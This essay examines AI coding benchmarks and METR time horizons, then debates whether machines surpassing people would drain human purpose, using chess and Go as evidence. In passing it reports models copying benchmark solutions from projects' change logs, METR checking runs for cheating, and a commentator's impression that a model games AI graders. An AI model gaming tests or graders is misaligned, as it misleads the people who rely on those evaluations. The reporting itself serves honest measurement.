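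Models can score above 70% even though 30% of the tasks are broken, partly because a broken task can be too easy rather than impossible. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' main complaint was that the tests covered so little that an incomplete repair could pass. Some models were also copying solutions from the projects' logs of past changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark for this reason.

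Tests that are too strict understate the models' ability, and leaked or lax ones overstate it, so the twenty points still missing on either benchmark don't measure how far the models are from human level. But the rise from almost nothing is too large for these faults to explain. Even if a model that scored 80.9% had passed all 82 faulty problems, it would still have solved more than three quarters of the rest, though memory must have helped with some.

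### Task length as a measure

A score of 80% also gives no idea of how hard the problems are for people. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposed a measure in human terms in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

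1. METR assembles self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it falls back on estimates, mostly by experts.
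3. The model attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
5. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the 50% horizon, and the point where it crosses 80% is the 80% horizon.

The curve amounts to a simple rule about odds. If *P* is the chance of success, *t* the time a person needs and *h* the 50% horizon, then

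P / (1 − P) = (h / t)^b

where *b* is a number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the odds are even. When *b* is 1, a task a quarter as long has odds of 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance.

The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and individual tasks can differ widely. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

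METR (2026) published these values in January, for a suite of 228 tasks:

| Model | 50% horizon in minutes | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

METR corrected a statistical mistake in March that affected the measurements, but the trend is far larger than such corrections. The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

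The warning follows from METR's need for plenty of tasks that a model fails in order to find where the model begins to fail. Few of its tasks were still too hard for the latest models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

The choice of tasks matters at shorter lengths too. When METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for GPT-4's March 2023 version fell by 35%, although neither model had changed. Both revisions made progress look faster. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and finds that difficulty for the AI systems hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, but rises steadily beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore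 much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. If this is right, METR's curve overstates the models' early progress but not their later progress.

Time horizons are much shorter when higher reliability is required. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as 4 hours. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, *b* equals 1, and the same curve would put the 99% horizon at about ten minutes. This figure is only an illustration, because METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. But the estimate suggests why a model that can sometimes finish two days' work may still need supervision on jobs that take a person half an hour.

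*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, was published on 20 November and used far longer, more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they continue the earlier trend.

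### Work inside the companies

METR warns against drawing conclusions about jobs from a time horizon. Its professionals are new to each task, like a new employee or a freelancer, and someone who knows the code may need much less time. Its tasks are also less messy than ordinary work, and agents did worse on the messier ones. Their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

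OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the company's internal data to estimate how often coding agents complete real research tasks by themselves. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. OpenAI has an interest in reporting high success rates for its own product, but all of these rates are below 50%.

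The kind of work seems to matter more than its length. October's success rate was 11 percentage points lower for the longer tasks than for the shorter ones. But agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the systems that run finished models for users. The trend over time is harder to interpret. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the same figures, relays OpenAI's caution that staff may have changed the tasks they hand over as the models improved. If staff handed over harder tasks, the agents have improved more than the percentages suggest.

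Naam uses these figures and similar ones from Google to attack the famous charts. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's measurements would be 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, so it isn't the harshest reading.

Much of the gap may come from how the two sides count time. Naam himself says that an expert in a particular field might finish METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. If experts are ten times faster, the remaining gap is only three- or fourfold, and the messiness of real work could plausibly account for that. METR's measurements could then be correct, but it would still be a mistake to treat them as forecasts of what an office can delegate. If Naam's figures are right, staff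 at two of the leading AI companies can rely on an agent to succeed four times out of five only on jobs that take about a quarter of an hour or less.

### Faster code and slower projects

An agent that fails half the time can still be very useful, or it can waste more time than it saves. METR tested this in 2025 in a randomised trial with experienced developers. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, a short summary of METR's work, reports that they were 19% slower with AI than without it. The trial used models from early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour, so it doesn't show whether today's models slow anyone down. It does show that a model can pass impressive tests and still slow down people who know their own code well.

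People who use current models don't want to lose them. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. At Anthropic, staff with access to an unreleased model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this figure comes from informal polls and interviews. METR estimated that, over the same year, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Individual productivity is different from progress in AI research, which also depends on computing power. Still, the gap between the two figures is a reason not to treat people's sense of their own speed as a measure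 of how much their company gets done.

Even an accurate report of faster coding would overstate the gain to a project, because writing code is only part of the work. Suppose coding takes up a share *s* of a project's time and AI makes it *k* times as fast. If nothing else changes, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

As an invented example, if coding takes half the time on a project and becomes ten times as fast, the whole project becomes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the code appeared instantly, the project would be only twice as fast, because the other half of the time goes to deciding what the program should do, agreeing on it with other people, checking the result and putting it into use.

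AI can also add to that remaining work. At OpenAI's October rate, a researcher who gives an agent ten tasks of four to eight hours can expect it to complete three or four, and must check all ten to find out which. The amount to check is also growing. By OpenAI's count, the work agents did per researcher each day rose from half an eight-hour day to 5.7 eight-hour days, and by mid-October more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once. Unless other agents can review this work reliably, researchers can use only as much of it as people can check.

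### Human level at what?

Coding now meets the first step of the claim in a fairly strong form. The best models succeed at least half the time on self-contained programming tasks that have a clear test of success and take a skilled professional many hours, or about a week according to the latest reports. The comparison is with professionals rather than amateurs, and a program scores the results, so they don't depend on a judge's taste. Programming skill also matters for cyberattacks and for building better AI, which makes coding relevant to more kinds of harm than poetry is.

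But software engineers also have to choose what is worth building, not just solve well-specified problems. In its November update, METR tested something close to this by asking models to design new evaluations of AI systems, which its researchers then scored. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

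A model can be brilliant at programming without the related skill of working out what another person wants. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user meant it to do, and that it seems very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, but one would expect such faults from training on automatic scores.

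Reviewing code takes similar judgement, because someone has to notice requirements that no test covers. A person or company is also responsible if the program loses customers' money, and better test scores do not transfer that responsibility to a machine. A society could let machines approve their own code, but that decision would concern trust and liability, which are separate from whether machines can write the code.

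People's advantage in judgement may not last. METR rated the newest models' evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. OpenAI's staff still think they are better than the models at choosing promising research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One of them, a specialist in the early stage of training, said he had a better sense than the models of which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would be true for long.

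## Loss of purpose: the argument and the replies

Suppose machines catch up with the OpenAI specialist who still trusts his own sense of which ideas deserve attention, and suppose he keeps his salary. He would be as rich and as safe as before, but his judgement would no longer make his team's work any better. People who fear a loss of purpose expect something like this to happen to everyone. Their argument has four steps:

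1. People find purpose in achieving things, in serving others, and in taking part in projects larger than themselves.
2. Each of these gives purpose only if a person's contribution makes a difference.
3. Once a machine does the work as well or better, the person's contribution makes no difference.
4. So the purpose goes.

In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025), the philosopher Harvey Lederman admitted that about once a week since ChatGPT came out, he had felt a fit of dread at the thought that everyone might lose their job. He doesn't care whether this takes two years or two hundred. He assumes the best case, in which AI kills nobody and machines meet everyone's needs, and asks whether life would then be worse.

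### Achievement

Lederman grew up thinking of discoveries as the grand prizes of life. His heroes were the polar explorers Roald Amundsen, who reached the South Pole in December 1911, and Robert Falcon Scott, who arrived a month later and was devastated not to be first. A discovery can be made only once, so if machines make all the remaining ones, people will have none left to make. That loss is irreparable if discovery is valuable in its own right.

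Lederman came to think that it isn't valuable in that way. If it turned out that aliens had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think less of Fleming's life, because he relieved human suffering and the aliens did not. Lederman concludes that a discovery matters because of what it brings about: the discoverer's joy, the understanding, and the solution to a practical problem.

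The example does show that being first matters little, but the aliens kept their penicillin to themselves. If a machine had found the drug a week before Fleming and sent it to hospitals, it would have saved his patients instead of him, leaving him only the joy and the understanding. Much of what Lederman values in Fleming's discovery is therefore a service to others, which machines can take over too.

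Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, offer a more exact account of what machines take away. Four things decide how great an achievement is:

- the value of what the person produces
- how far the person's own actions, and not luck, brought it about
- what it cost the person in effort, time, attention or stress
- how freely the person chose to do it

They weigh all four together, so something can score low on one and still be an achievement. Mozart may have written an opera with less effort than a lesser composer would have needed, without the opera being a lesser achievement.

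When a machine takes over a whole job, people lose the achievements that went with it. When people work alongside machines, the effect depends on their role. Those who maintain the machines resemble a touring musician's road crew, who make the concert possible but don't perform. Those who follow a machine's instructions, like Amazon warehouse workers on routes planned by an algorithm, lose the chance to be creative. Those who direct the machines keep the most opportunity for achievement, though even they can lose some credit. AlphaGo's designers built and supervised the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, but its moves surprised them, and they can hardly claim those moves as their own.

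A programmer who hands tasks to coding agents is in much the same position as AlphaGo's designers. The more the agent works out by itself, the less of the program is the programmer's achievement, although choosing the task and catching the agent's mistakes may still count.

Danaher and Nyholm call these losses achievement gaps. Gaps in many jobs don't prove that people will achieve less overall, because a tool can also help people achieve new things, such as making an app they could never have programmed alone. Danaher and Nyholm doubt that most displaced workers will get more valuable things to do, but their prediction could be right for some trades and not others.

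### Service

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave the word "robot" its modern use, the manager of a robot factory promises to free everybody from poverty and "the degradation of labor". His engineer replies that there was "something great in humility". Lederman partly agrees with the engineer. He thinks that meeting other people's significant needs makes one's own life go well, and that such service, unlike discovery, is good in itself. In a "post-instrumental" world, where machines meet all the important needs, hardly anyone could serve others in this way.

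Lederman says everyone should agree that this would be some loss. The hard pessimists believe that nothing could make up for it. Lederman is drawn to this view but rejects it, partly because pessimists overlook how bad most work is. In 2021 Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan, published a post called "Lying Flat is Justice" about giving up work to read and do as he pleased, and it resonated with overworked young Chinese. Lederman also quotes Danaher's book *Automation and Utopia*, which welcomes the end of human labour because "Work is bad for most people most of the time."

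His other reason is moral. He can think of no stranger narcissism than regretting the end of other people's disease and need because it takes away your chance to be a hero.

The young Karl Marx would have sided with the pessimists. In his 1844 notebooks, people fully realise their nature by producing what others need, so the end of needed work would in a way be the end of humanity. Lederman attributes this view to "misplaced machismo" and to how he and Marx were brought up. His moral argument is better, because the origin of a belief doesn't show whether it is true. The aim of service is to end the need for it. A doctor who wants diseases to continue so that she can go on curing them has stopped caring about her patients. Someone who values service for the right reasons should be glad when the need disappears, even if she then misses the work.

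Bostrom extends the idea of redundancy to the family. According to Lederman, he suggests in *Deep Utopia* (2024) that loving parents might give up raising their own children, because if they sometimes lost their temper and a robot never did, it would be selfish to get in its way. Lederman isn't sure, because much of this care meets small needs, and the value of people looking after each other might outweigh their doing it less well.

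Some needs can also be met only by a particular person. If a girl wants her father to watch her in the school play, a more attentive spectator cannot replace him, so the third step of the argument fails for such needs however good the machines become. These needs are probably more common among family and friends than in paid work, so they offer little comfort to someone whose purpose comes from a profession.

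### Shared projects and the grief that remains

Lederman dreads losing the feeling that he is part of humanity's grand projects, such as the advancement of knowledge and the creation of art, more than he dreads losing his own work. He describes his research as a backwater, but he understands enough of what the leading people do to feel that he belongs to the same effort. Among superintelligent machines he would lose that understanding, and their work would be as alien to him as ours is to a cockroach, a comparison he takes from Hofstadter.

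He still thinks such a world could be far better than ours, with the love of family and friends, art beyond anything people have made, and journeys to Mars. People could also seek understanding for its own sake, even if a machine had already found every truth. That doesn't console him much, because he was trained to produce knowledge, not just acquire it.

So he is no longer pessimistic, but he still grieves. He compares the loss to the decline of the dialects in Val Camonica, the valley in the Italian Alps where his in-laws live. The dialects have different words for chestnuts that are boiled, dried, or dried and then boiled with seasoning, and every hundred yards of the path to the summer pastures has a name. Young people now drive up too fast to name the places. Old people mourn what has gone, but they don't want to return to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal.

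The comparison illustrates that it can be reasonable to grieve for something and still think the world is better without it. In reply to a reader, Lederman said he wanted to show that much of the hostility to a world without work is personal grief and not a well-founded belief that such a world would be worse. If he is right, we can infer from the strength of people's dread how attached they are to their present lives, but very little about how good the alternative would be.

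His answer is weakest on the shared projects, because family life and tourism on Mars don't replace taking part in the search for truth. But most people already understand very little of modern mathematics or physics. They either don't feel part of those projects now, or feel part of them because other human beings do the work. Either way, they would not lose quite what Lederman fears losing.

### Imitation and abundance

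Lederman assumes that people would enjoy the machines' art, but the writer Erik Hoel fears that it would be empty. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *The semantic apocalypse* (2019), he describes the liturgies of Hildegard of Bingen, a medieval abbess who saw visions all her life, and hears in them a longing for the world of those visions. A neural network could learn her patterns and produce new liturgies that might sound the same but would express nobody's longing. Hoel calls this draining of meaning from art through imitation the "semantic apocalypse". He asks readers to imagine their dread at a website that shows them a new and perfect Shakespeare sonnet every time they click.

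The survival of chess doesn't reassure Hoel, because people watch a game to find out which player will win under the same arbitrary rules, but they read a poem for the poem itself. He therefore wonders how much a "certified human" sticker would matter.

Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who published Lederman's essay on his blog, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same endless supply. In his 2024 talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, he asks "What are we still for?" if AI goes well and does almost any task at least as well as people. He never wanted to frame the pictures he made with AI, however good, because he could refresh the page and get a thousand more just as good. The AI never commits to one work, but people don't live long enough to write every book that someone might ask for, so when a writer says "this is my book", the choice means something.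 Aaronson suspects that frailty and mortality will remain the main source of human specialness after all the others have gone.

Aaronson also separates what the Beatles did into technical execution and ideas about where the music of the 1960s should go. A program that turned out 5,000 more songs like "Yesterday" would match only the execution. The Beatles also changed what listeners wanted, so people now judge songs by standards the band helped to set. He asks why anyone would follow a machine in one new direction when they could see a thousand others it might just as well have taken.

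He concedes that this is unfair to the machines, because the argument depends on people looking at the alternatives. A company could have an AI write one album, delete everything else and invent a life story for the supposed artist. The blind comparisons of songs suggest casual listeners would often be fooled, but many streaming users say they would skip a track that was openly AI-made. Aaronson is probably right about audiences who know and care who made a work, and Hoel is probably right about those who don't.

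Both focus mainly on finished works and their audiences, although many people who write or play have almost no audience. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, distinguishes the value of the product from the value of the process, which includes exercising imagination and judgement. Aaronson's eleven-year-old daughter enjoys writing fantasy stories. GPT can write stories that may be technically better, but it can't do her imagining for her. She loses nothing if she writes for the pleasure of inventing things, though she may lose a great deal if she hopes to be a famous author.

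### Chosen obstacles

The Japanese word *ikigai* means a reason or purpose to live. In *Introducing the concept of ikigai to the ethics of AI*, Soenke Ziesche and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy expect AI to change how people spend their days, and therefore which kinds of *ikigai* they can find. Writers usually credit the term "ikigai risk" to Yampolskiy, who discussed it on Lex Fridman's podcast, as IAI's *The Japanese philosophy that could save us from AI* reports. Ziesche says he coined the short form "i-risk" in the Ikigai Podcast episode *The Impact of AI on Ikigai With Dr. Soenke Ziesche*.

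In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) describe ikigai risk as a loss of meaning among people who are safe and comfortable but worse than machines at every meaningful activity. They mention that people might create artificial constraints to stay relevant, and wonder whether a purpose preserved this way could satisfy anyone.

The Canadian philosopher Bernard Suits thought that games could give people a sense of purpose when nothing else needed doing. He defined games, in a phrase Lederman quotes, as "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Lederman prefers to call them "artificial projects", because the definition covers much more than chess and bridge, including learning a piece on the piano, training for a marathon, and even the race to the South Pole. He thinks Amundsen and Scott led lives full of purpose, so he can hardly object that unnecessary obstacles are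 too trivial to give a life purpose.

The philosopher Steven Hales makes a similar case in Quillette's *AI and the Transformation of the Human Spirit*. He believes that each person's ambition stays near a fixed level, and that this is why Stephen King and J. K. Rowling keep writing when they could live on their money, and why people climb Kilimanjaro when a helicopter could take them to the top. These examples show that some people want difficulty, but not that everyone has a fixed level of ambition or that it would last in a world where all difficulty was optional.

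Obstacles that people choose, rather than face out of need, can still give them a sense of purpose through achievement, at least where people take them up together. A hard game does well on three of Danaher and Nyholm's four criteria for achievement, because the players cause the result, put effort into it and choose it freely. The result itself has little value, but Danaher and Nyholm accept that even a result of no value can be an achievement if it reveals some excellence, as Lee Sedol's titles did. However, they also point out that nobody earns more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder, for example by hopping upstairs on one leg with the shopping. I think mountaineers escape this objection largely because other climbers share their rules and know what a climb demands.

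Games and sports are a poor substitute for service. If a surgeon walks out halfway through an operation, the patient may die, but if a runner drops out of a marathon, little changes for anyone else. Being depended on as a surgeon is can be a heavy burden, but it is also most of what people mean when they say they want to be useful. A football team depends on its goalkeeper less, since the match matters only because the players have agreed to care about it.

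One reader of Lederman's essay, Jason Polak, objected that only a sheltered academic could imagine most people finding meaning in goals that don't go beyond games. Lederman answered that academics may be worse at finding meaning that way than others, because they love their jobs. Another reader, retired for more than four years, wrote that he watches films and plays video games, and that he doesn't look for meaning and is happy.

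### Is it only a professional's fear?

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks intellectuals are generalising from their own case. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind in July, Cowen (2026) predicts that for a long time people will have too much meaning, to the point of exhaustion. They will have to rebuild nearly every institution, which he considers the most ambitious task humanity has ever undertaken. Americans took forty years to make the best use of electricity, and he thinks AI will take less time, but more than a year or two. Meanwhile, he expects people to gather data that the machines lack, take part in experiments, help other countries adopt AI on their own terms, and argue about where political legitimacy lies. He expects AI to be better at that argument, but doesn't believe people will leave it to the machines.

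This challenges the third step of the argument, because a machine that can do the work better makes a person redundant only if other people let it do the work. But Cowen's prediction covers the coming decades, and he allows that people may be left to play the flute and pet sheep "in some very distant future". The work of rebuilding institutions also eventually ends, unless the machines keep changing so fast that people have to start again, a prospect Cowen finds tiring.

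He guesses that 85% of people outside universities would like the sound of a life that was more about looks, conversation and the outdoors, and less about books. The number is rhetorical and doesn't come from a survey. Cowen admits that his wish for more people like himself may be selfish. Lederman acknowledges that professional Americans have become "workists", who make sense of their lives through their careers.

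But people can depend on work for purpose without loving their careers or hoping to make a discovery. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, cites the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who studied the rise of "deaths of despair" in the United States. They found that jobs had supported the customs and routines of working-class life, and they blamed the despair more on the loss of meaning, dignity, marriage and community than on the loss of money. Still, these workers lost income and standing in a country where most others kept their jobs, so their experience may not show how people would fare in a rich world where nobody has to work.

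Scripter also tests the common reply that people can find purpose elsewhere, in families, sport, religion or civic life, and that these may be better sources than most jobs. The economist Daniel Susskind argues that work seems so important now because people spend most of their lives at it. Scripter grants that the link between work and meaning depends on the society, but thinks this makes the near future look worse. People in a society built around work can't change what matters to them at will. A job lets them influence others and serves as proof that they are respectable. Someone who loses their job while the neighbours keep theirs may feel like a failure, whatever hobbies are available.

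This is a good reason to expect a miserable transition, but a much weaker reason to expect misery afterwards. Scripter, following Bostrom, accepts that the damage may not occur in a world that has long been without jobs, and Lederman expects the next generation to know how to live in such a world.

### When machines are equal and when they are better

The third step of the argument does not distinguish between machines that do the work as well as people and machines that do it better. For some losses this difference is crucial, and so is the number of machines.

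Take an invented hospital with 100 patients a day, a doctor who can treat 20 of them, and machines that can treat *M*. The difference the doctor makes is the number of patients treated with her help minus the number treated without it:

min(100, *M* + 20) − min(100, *M*)

If the machines can treat 80 of the 100 patients, she makes a difference to 20 people. If they can treat 90, she makes a difference to 10, and if they can treat all 100, to nobody. Patients still need her while there are too few machines or they cost too much to run, but once there are enough, she is redundant even if they are only as good as she is.

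She could then take up other useful work, so people in general would lose the chance to be useful only if cheap and plentiful machines could provide nearly everything that people need, including nursing, repairs and childcare. Machines that write, compose and program at human level would still leave much of that work to people.

| What people lose | What machines would have to do | Is it enough to equal people? |
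|---|---|---|
| Meaning in art, as Hoel fears | Imitate artists convincingly and without limit | Yes |
| Achievement in a particular job | Do the task well enough, at lower cost | Yes |
| The chance to discover something first | Work faster than people, or in far greater numbers | Yes, if there are enough of them |
| The chance to be useful at all | Meet nearly every need, cheaply and in any quantity | Only if they equal people at nearly everything |
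| Understanding of the great projects | Do work that people can't follow | No |
| *Ikigai*, as Grey and Segerie define the risk | Surpass people at every meaningful activity | No |

The claim about creative machines is therefore best supported for the narrowest harm, which is that a songwriter or a programmer can lose the point of a career to a machine that is as good and much cheaper. The fear that Lederman shares with Hofstadter depends on machines that think better than people do. If a machine thought only as well as people, they could follow its work as they follow the work of colleagues, though they might not keep up with the amount of it.

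### Would it be an existential catastrophe?

If machines surpass people at nearly everything, and everyone is safe, free and rich, could this still be what Bostrom calls a flawed realisation, a future that falls far short of what it could have been?

The answer depends on what makes a future valuable. If only happiness counts, a world without disease, poverty or bad jobs is a gain, provided that people really are happy in it. If usefulness is one good among several, its loss has to be weighed against the growth of the others. Let *w* be the share of a good future's value that comes from people being useful, and let *g* be the factor by which all the other goods grow when machines do the work. The fraction of the value that remains is

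(1 − *w*) × *g*

The loss would be a catastrophe by Greaves's more lenient threshold only if this number were below 0.5. That requires usefulness to account for more than half of everything worth having if the other goods don't grow, and more than two thirds if they grow by half. With that same growth, someone who puts usefulness at 30% should consider the new world slightly better than the old one, because 0.7 × 1.5 is 1.05.

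A pessimist can reject this way of adding up goods. For the Marx of 1844, people become fully human through productive work for others, and without it the other goods might be worth very little. On this view the safe, rich world is a flawed realisation. But the view seems to imply that people who are too ill or disabled to do anything for others lead nearly worthless lives today. It also implies that we should prefer a future with enough disease and poverty to keep people useful. A pessimist could answer that the sick share in a world that other human beings run, so the loss comes only when no humans run it. That answer avoids the implication about the sick, but the view still favours a world with more suffering.

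The harm could meet the test of scope if the machines spread everywhere. A community that banned them would still have work that needed doing, but its members would know they had chosen to need it. That would make their farming and nursing a little like one of Suits's games.

The argument from loss of purpose is weakest on permanence. The grief of people who lived for their work ends when they die, unless they teach their children to feel it. The lack of needed work could last much longer, but not necessarily against anyone's will. A society that still governed itself could reserve jobs such as teaching or nursing for people if it found life without needed work unbearable. If it could no longer make that decision, the permanent loss would be its power to govern itself, which even people with plenty of purpose could lose.

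## What people do once machines surpass them

If people see a point in an activity only when they make a difference, they should gradually give it up once machines do it better. Chess and Go players have lived with far better machines for years, so their behaviour is a test of that prediction. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 at Go in March 2016. The Korean novelist Chang Kang-myoung calls what then happened to the Go world "the future that came first". ZDNet Korea's *AI에게 지고 웃은 이세돌, '먼저 온 미래'를 껴안다* (2026) used the phrase on the tenth anniversary of Lee's match.

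### Chess since Deep Blue

The gap in chess is now enormous. Jacobs, in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, puts the program Stockfish at a rating of about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best player in history. On the Elo scale, a player who trails by *d* points can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

points a game. For a gap of 800 that is about 0.01, or one point in a hundred games. Engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines, so the figure is rough, but nobody doubts who would win.

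People still joined chess federations after machines surpassed them. The American federation had roughly 52,000 members in 1983, according to US Chess (2023), and a record 94,948 in February 2020, according to US Chess' *FY 2024-25 Promotional Memberships Report*. The pandemic then reduced that number by 45% in fourteen months. Membership recovered to a new record of 117,716 in February 2024, and a June 2026 copy of US Chess' *Mission and Vision* page puts it at just over 111,000. In England, the national federation has reached 20,000 members for the first time, according to Chessdom's *The English Chess Federation crosses the 20 000 members mark*.

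Online growth has been much faster. Chess.com had one million members in 2010 and 100 million in 2022, according to its *Chess Stats*, and more than 252 million by the end of March 2026, according to *2026 Q1* (2026). Most of these are dormant accounts or occasional visitors, since only 9.7 million people used the site on an average day that quarter, though daily use was up 17.7% on the year before. People played 23 million games against each other on the site on 17 February 2026, according to *State of Chess* (2026). Many also like playing the computer, which was the opponent in 45% of the site's games in February 2023, according to *Chess Boom Hits New Heights With 1 Billion Games Played In February* (2023).

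Chess has grown even though machines can beat every human player, which rules out the simple prediction that people abandon a game once this happens. The growth doesn't show that strong engines made chess popular. *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026) links the recent growth to a young Indian world champion, an esports tournament and a Netflix documentary, and cheap internet access must have helped as well. Chess might have grown even more without engines.

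The best players also still earn a living. Carlsen won $1,455,276 in prize money from 16 events in 2025, Firstpost reports. Kun.uz's *Abdusattorov and Sindarov among 2025’s top chess earners* (2026) puts the second-placed player at $889,600 and the tenth at $349,900. Only 17 players in the world won $100,000 or more in 2024, according to *The Top Chess Prizewinners In 2024, And How Much They Won*. These totals exclude income from teaching and broadcasting, which have become businesses of their own. Sherwood News' *How the Chess.com empire makes more than $100M a year* mentions Levy Rozman, who has five million YouTube subscribers for his chess videos. These figures don't show whether more people make a good living from chess now than in 1997.

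Engines have changed how top chess players prepare and play. Jacobs describes masters who play their first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following lines that an engine has checked. All 12 classical games of the 2018 world championship match ended in draws. After another exhausting title defence in 2021, Carlsen gave up the championship, citing a lack of motivation, and turned to faster games and to "freestyle" chess, which shuffles the starting position so that memorised openings are useless. Some younger players choose moves that engines rate as slightly inferior, because opponents are less likely to have prepared for them. Much as Suits's account of games would suggest, players picked a new obstacle after machines had spoiled part of the old one.

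### Go since AlphaGo

Lee Sedol did retire from professional Go, in 2019, and he explained why in an August 2026 interview for a Korean newspaper by 연 (2026), *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람...당황할 필요없다*. He laughed as he called himself, in a way, the first person to lose his job to AI. He had learned Go as an art, which he thought should have no correct answers, but he felt that AI had players in effect studying from an answer sheet. He had also hoped to advance the game and inspire others by showing them a way forward. Once he had to follow the machine and try to understand it, he could no longer do that, and the profession lost its meaning for him.

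No employer had replaced Lee, and he could have kept playing for prize money. He lost what Lederman feared losing, a part in finding things out. It took a machine better than every human to cause that loss, and Lee's ambition had been to lead the whole field. An amateur who plays for fun never had such a role to lose. Lee has since written books, designed board games and taught at a university, and he says he is still looking for his main occupation. He would play AlphaGo again, and he considers it an honour to have been the first.

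Other professionals stayed and learned from the machines. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each position they asked KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person, for its own best move, and then for the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. They scored the human move as

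quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

with both win rates in per cent. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance and the player's gives 52%, the player scores 97.

The quality of Go players' moves hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Shin and colleagues also looked at the first move in each game that created a sequence not found in any earlier recorded game. These new moves began to come earlier and got better. Before AlphaGo, they were about 0.61 points worse in quality than ordinary moves. Afterwards, ordinary moves improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11, which narrowed the gap to 0.09.

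The professionals' improvement does not seem to come only from memorising the program's moves. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% improved as well. Players also made better moves right after an opponent had departed from the program's line, when a memorised sequence would not have helped. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, yet the quality of the moves after that still rose.

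The study covers only the first 60 moves of each game, though, and a professional game can easily last more than 200. In *How Go players disempower themselves to AI*, a Go teacher whom commenters call Ashe argues that all the improvement comes in those 60 moves, where players can imitate what they have memorised, and that they play no better than before in the decisive later stages. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, TuesdayBornWhale (2025) makes the same case at greater length. The two writers are apparently the same person, so this is probably one objection.

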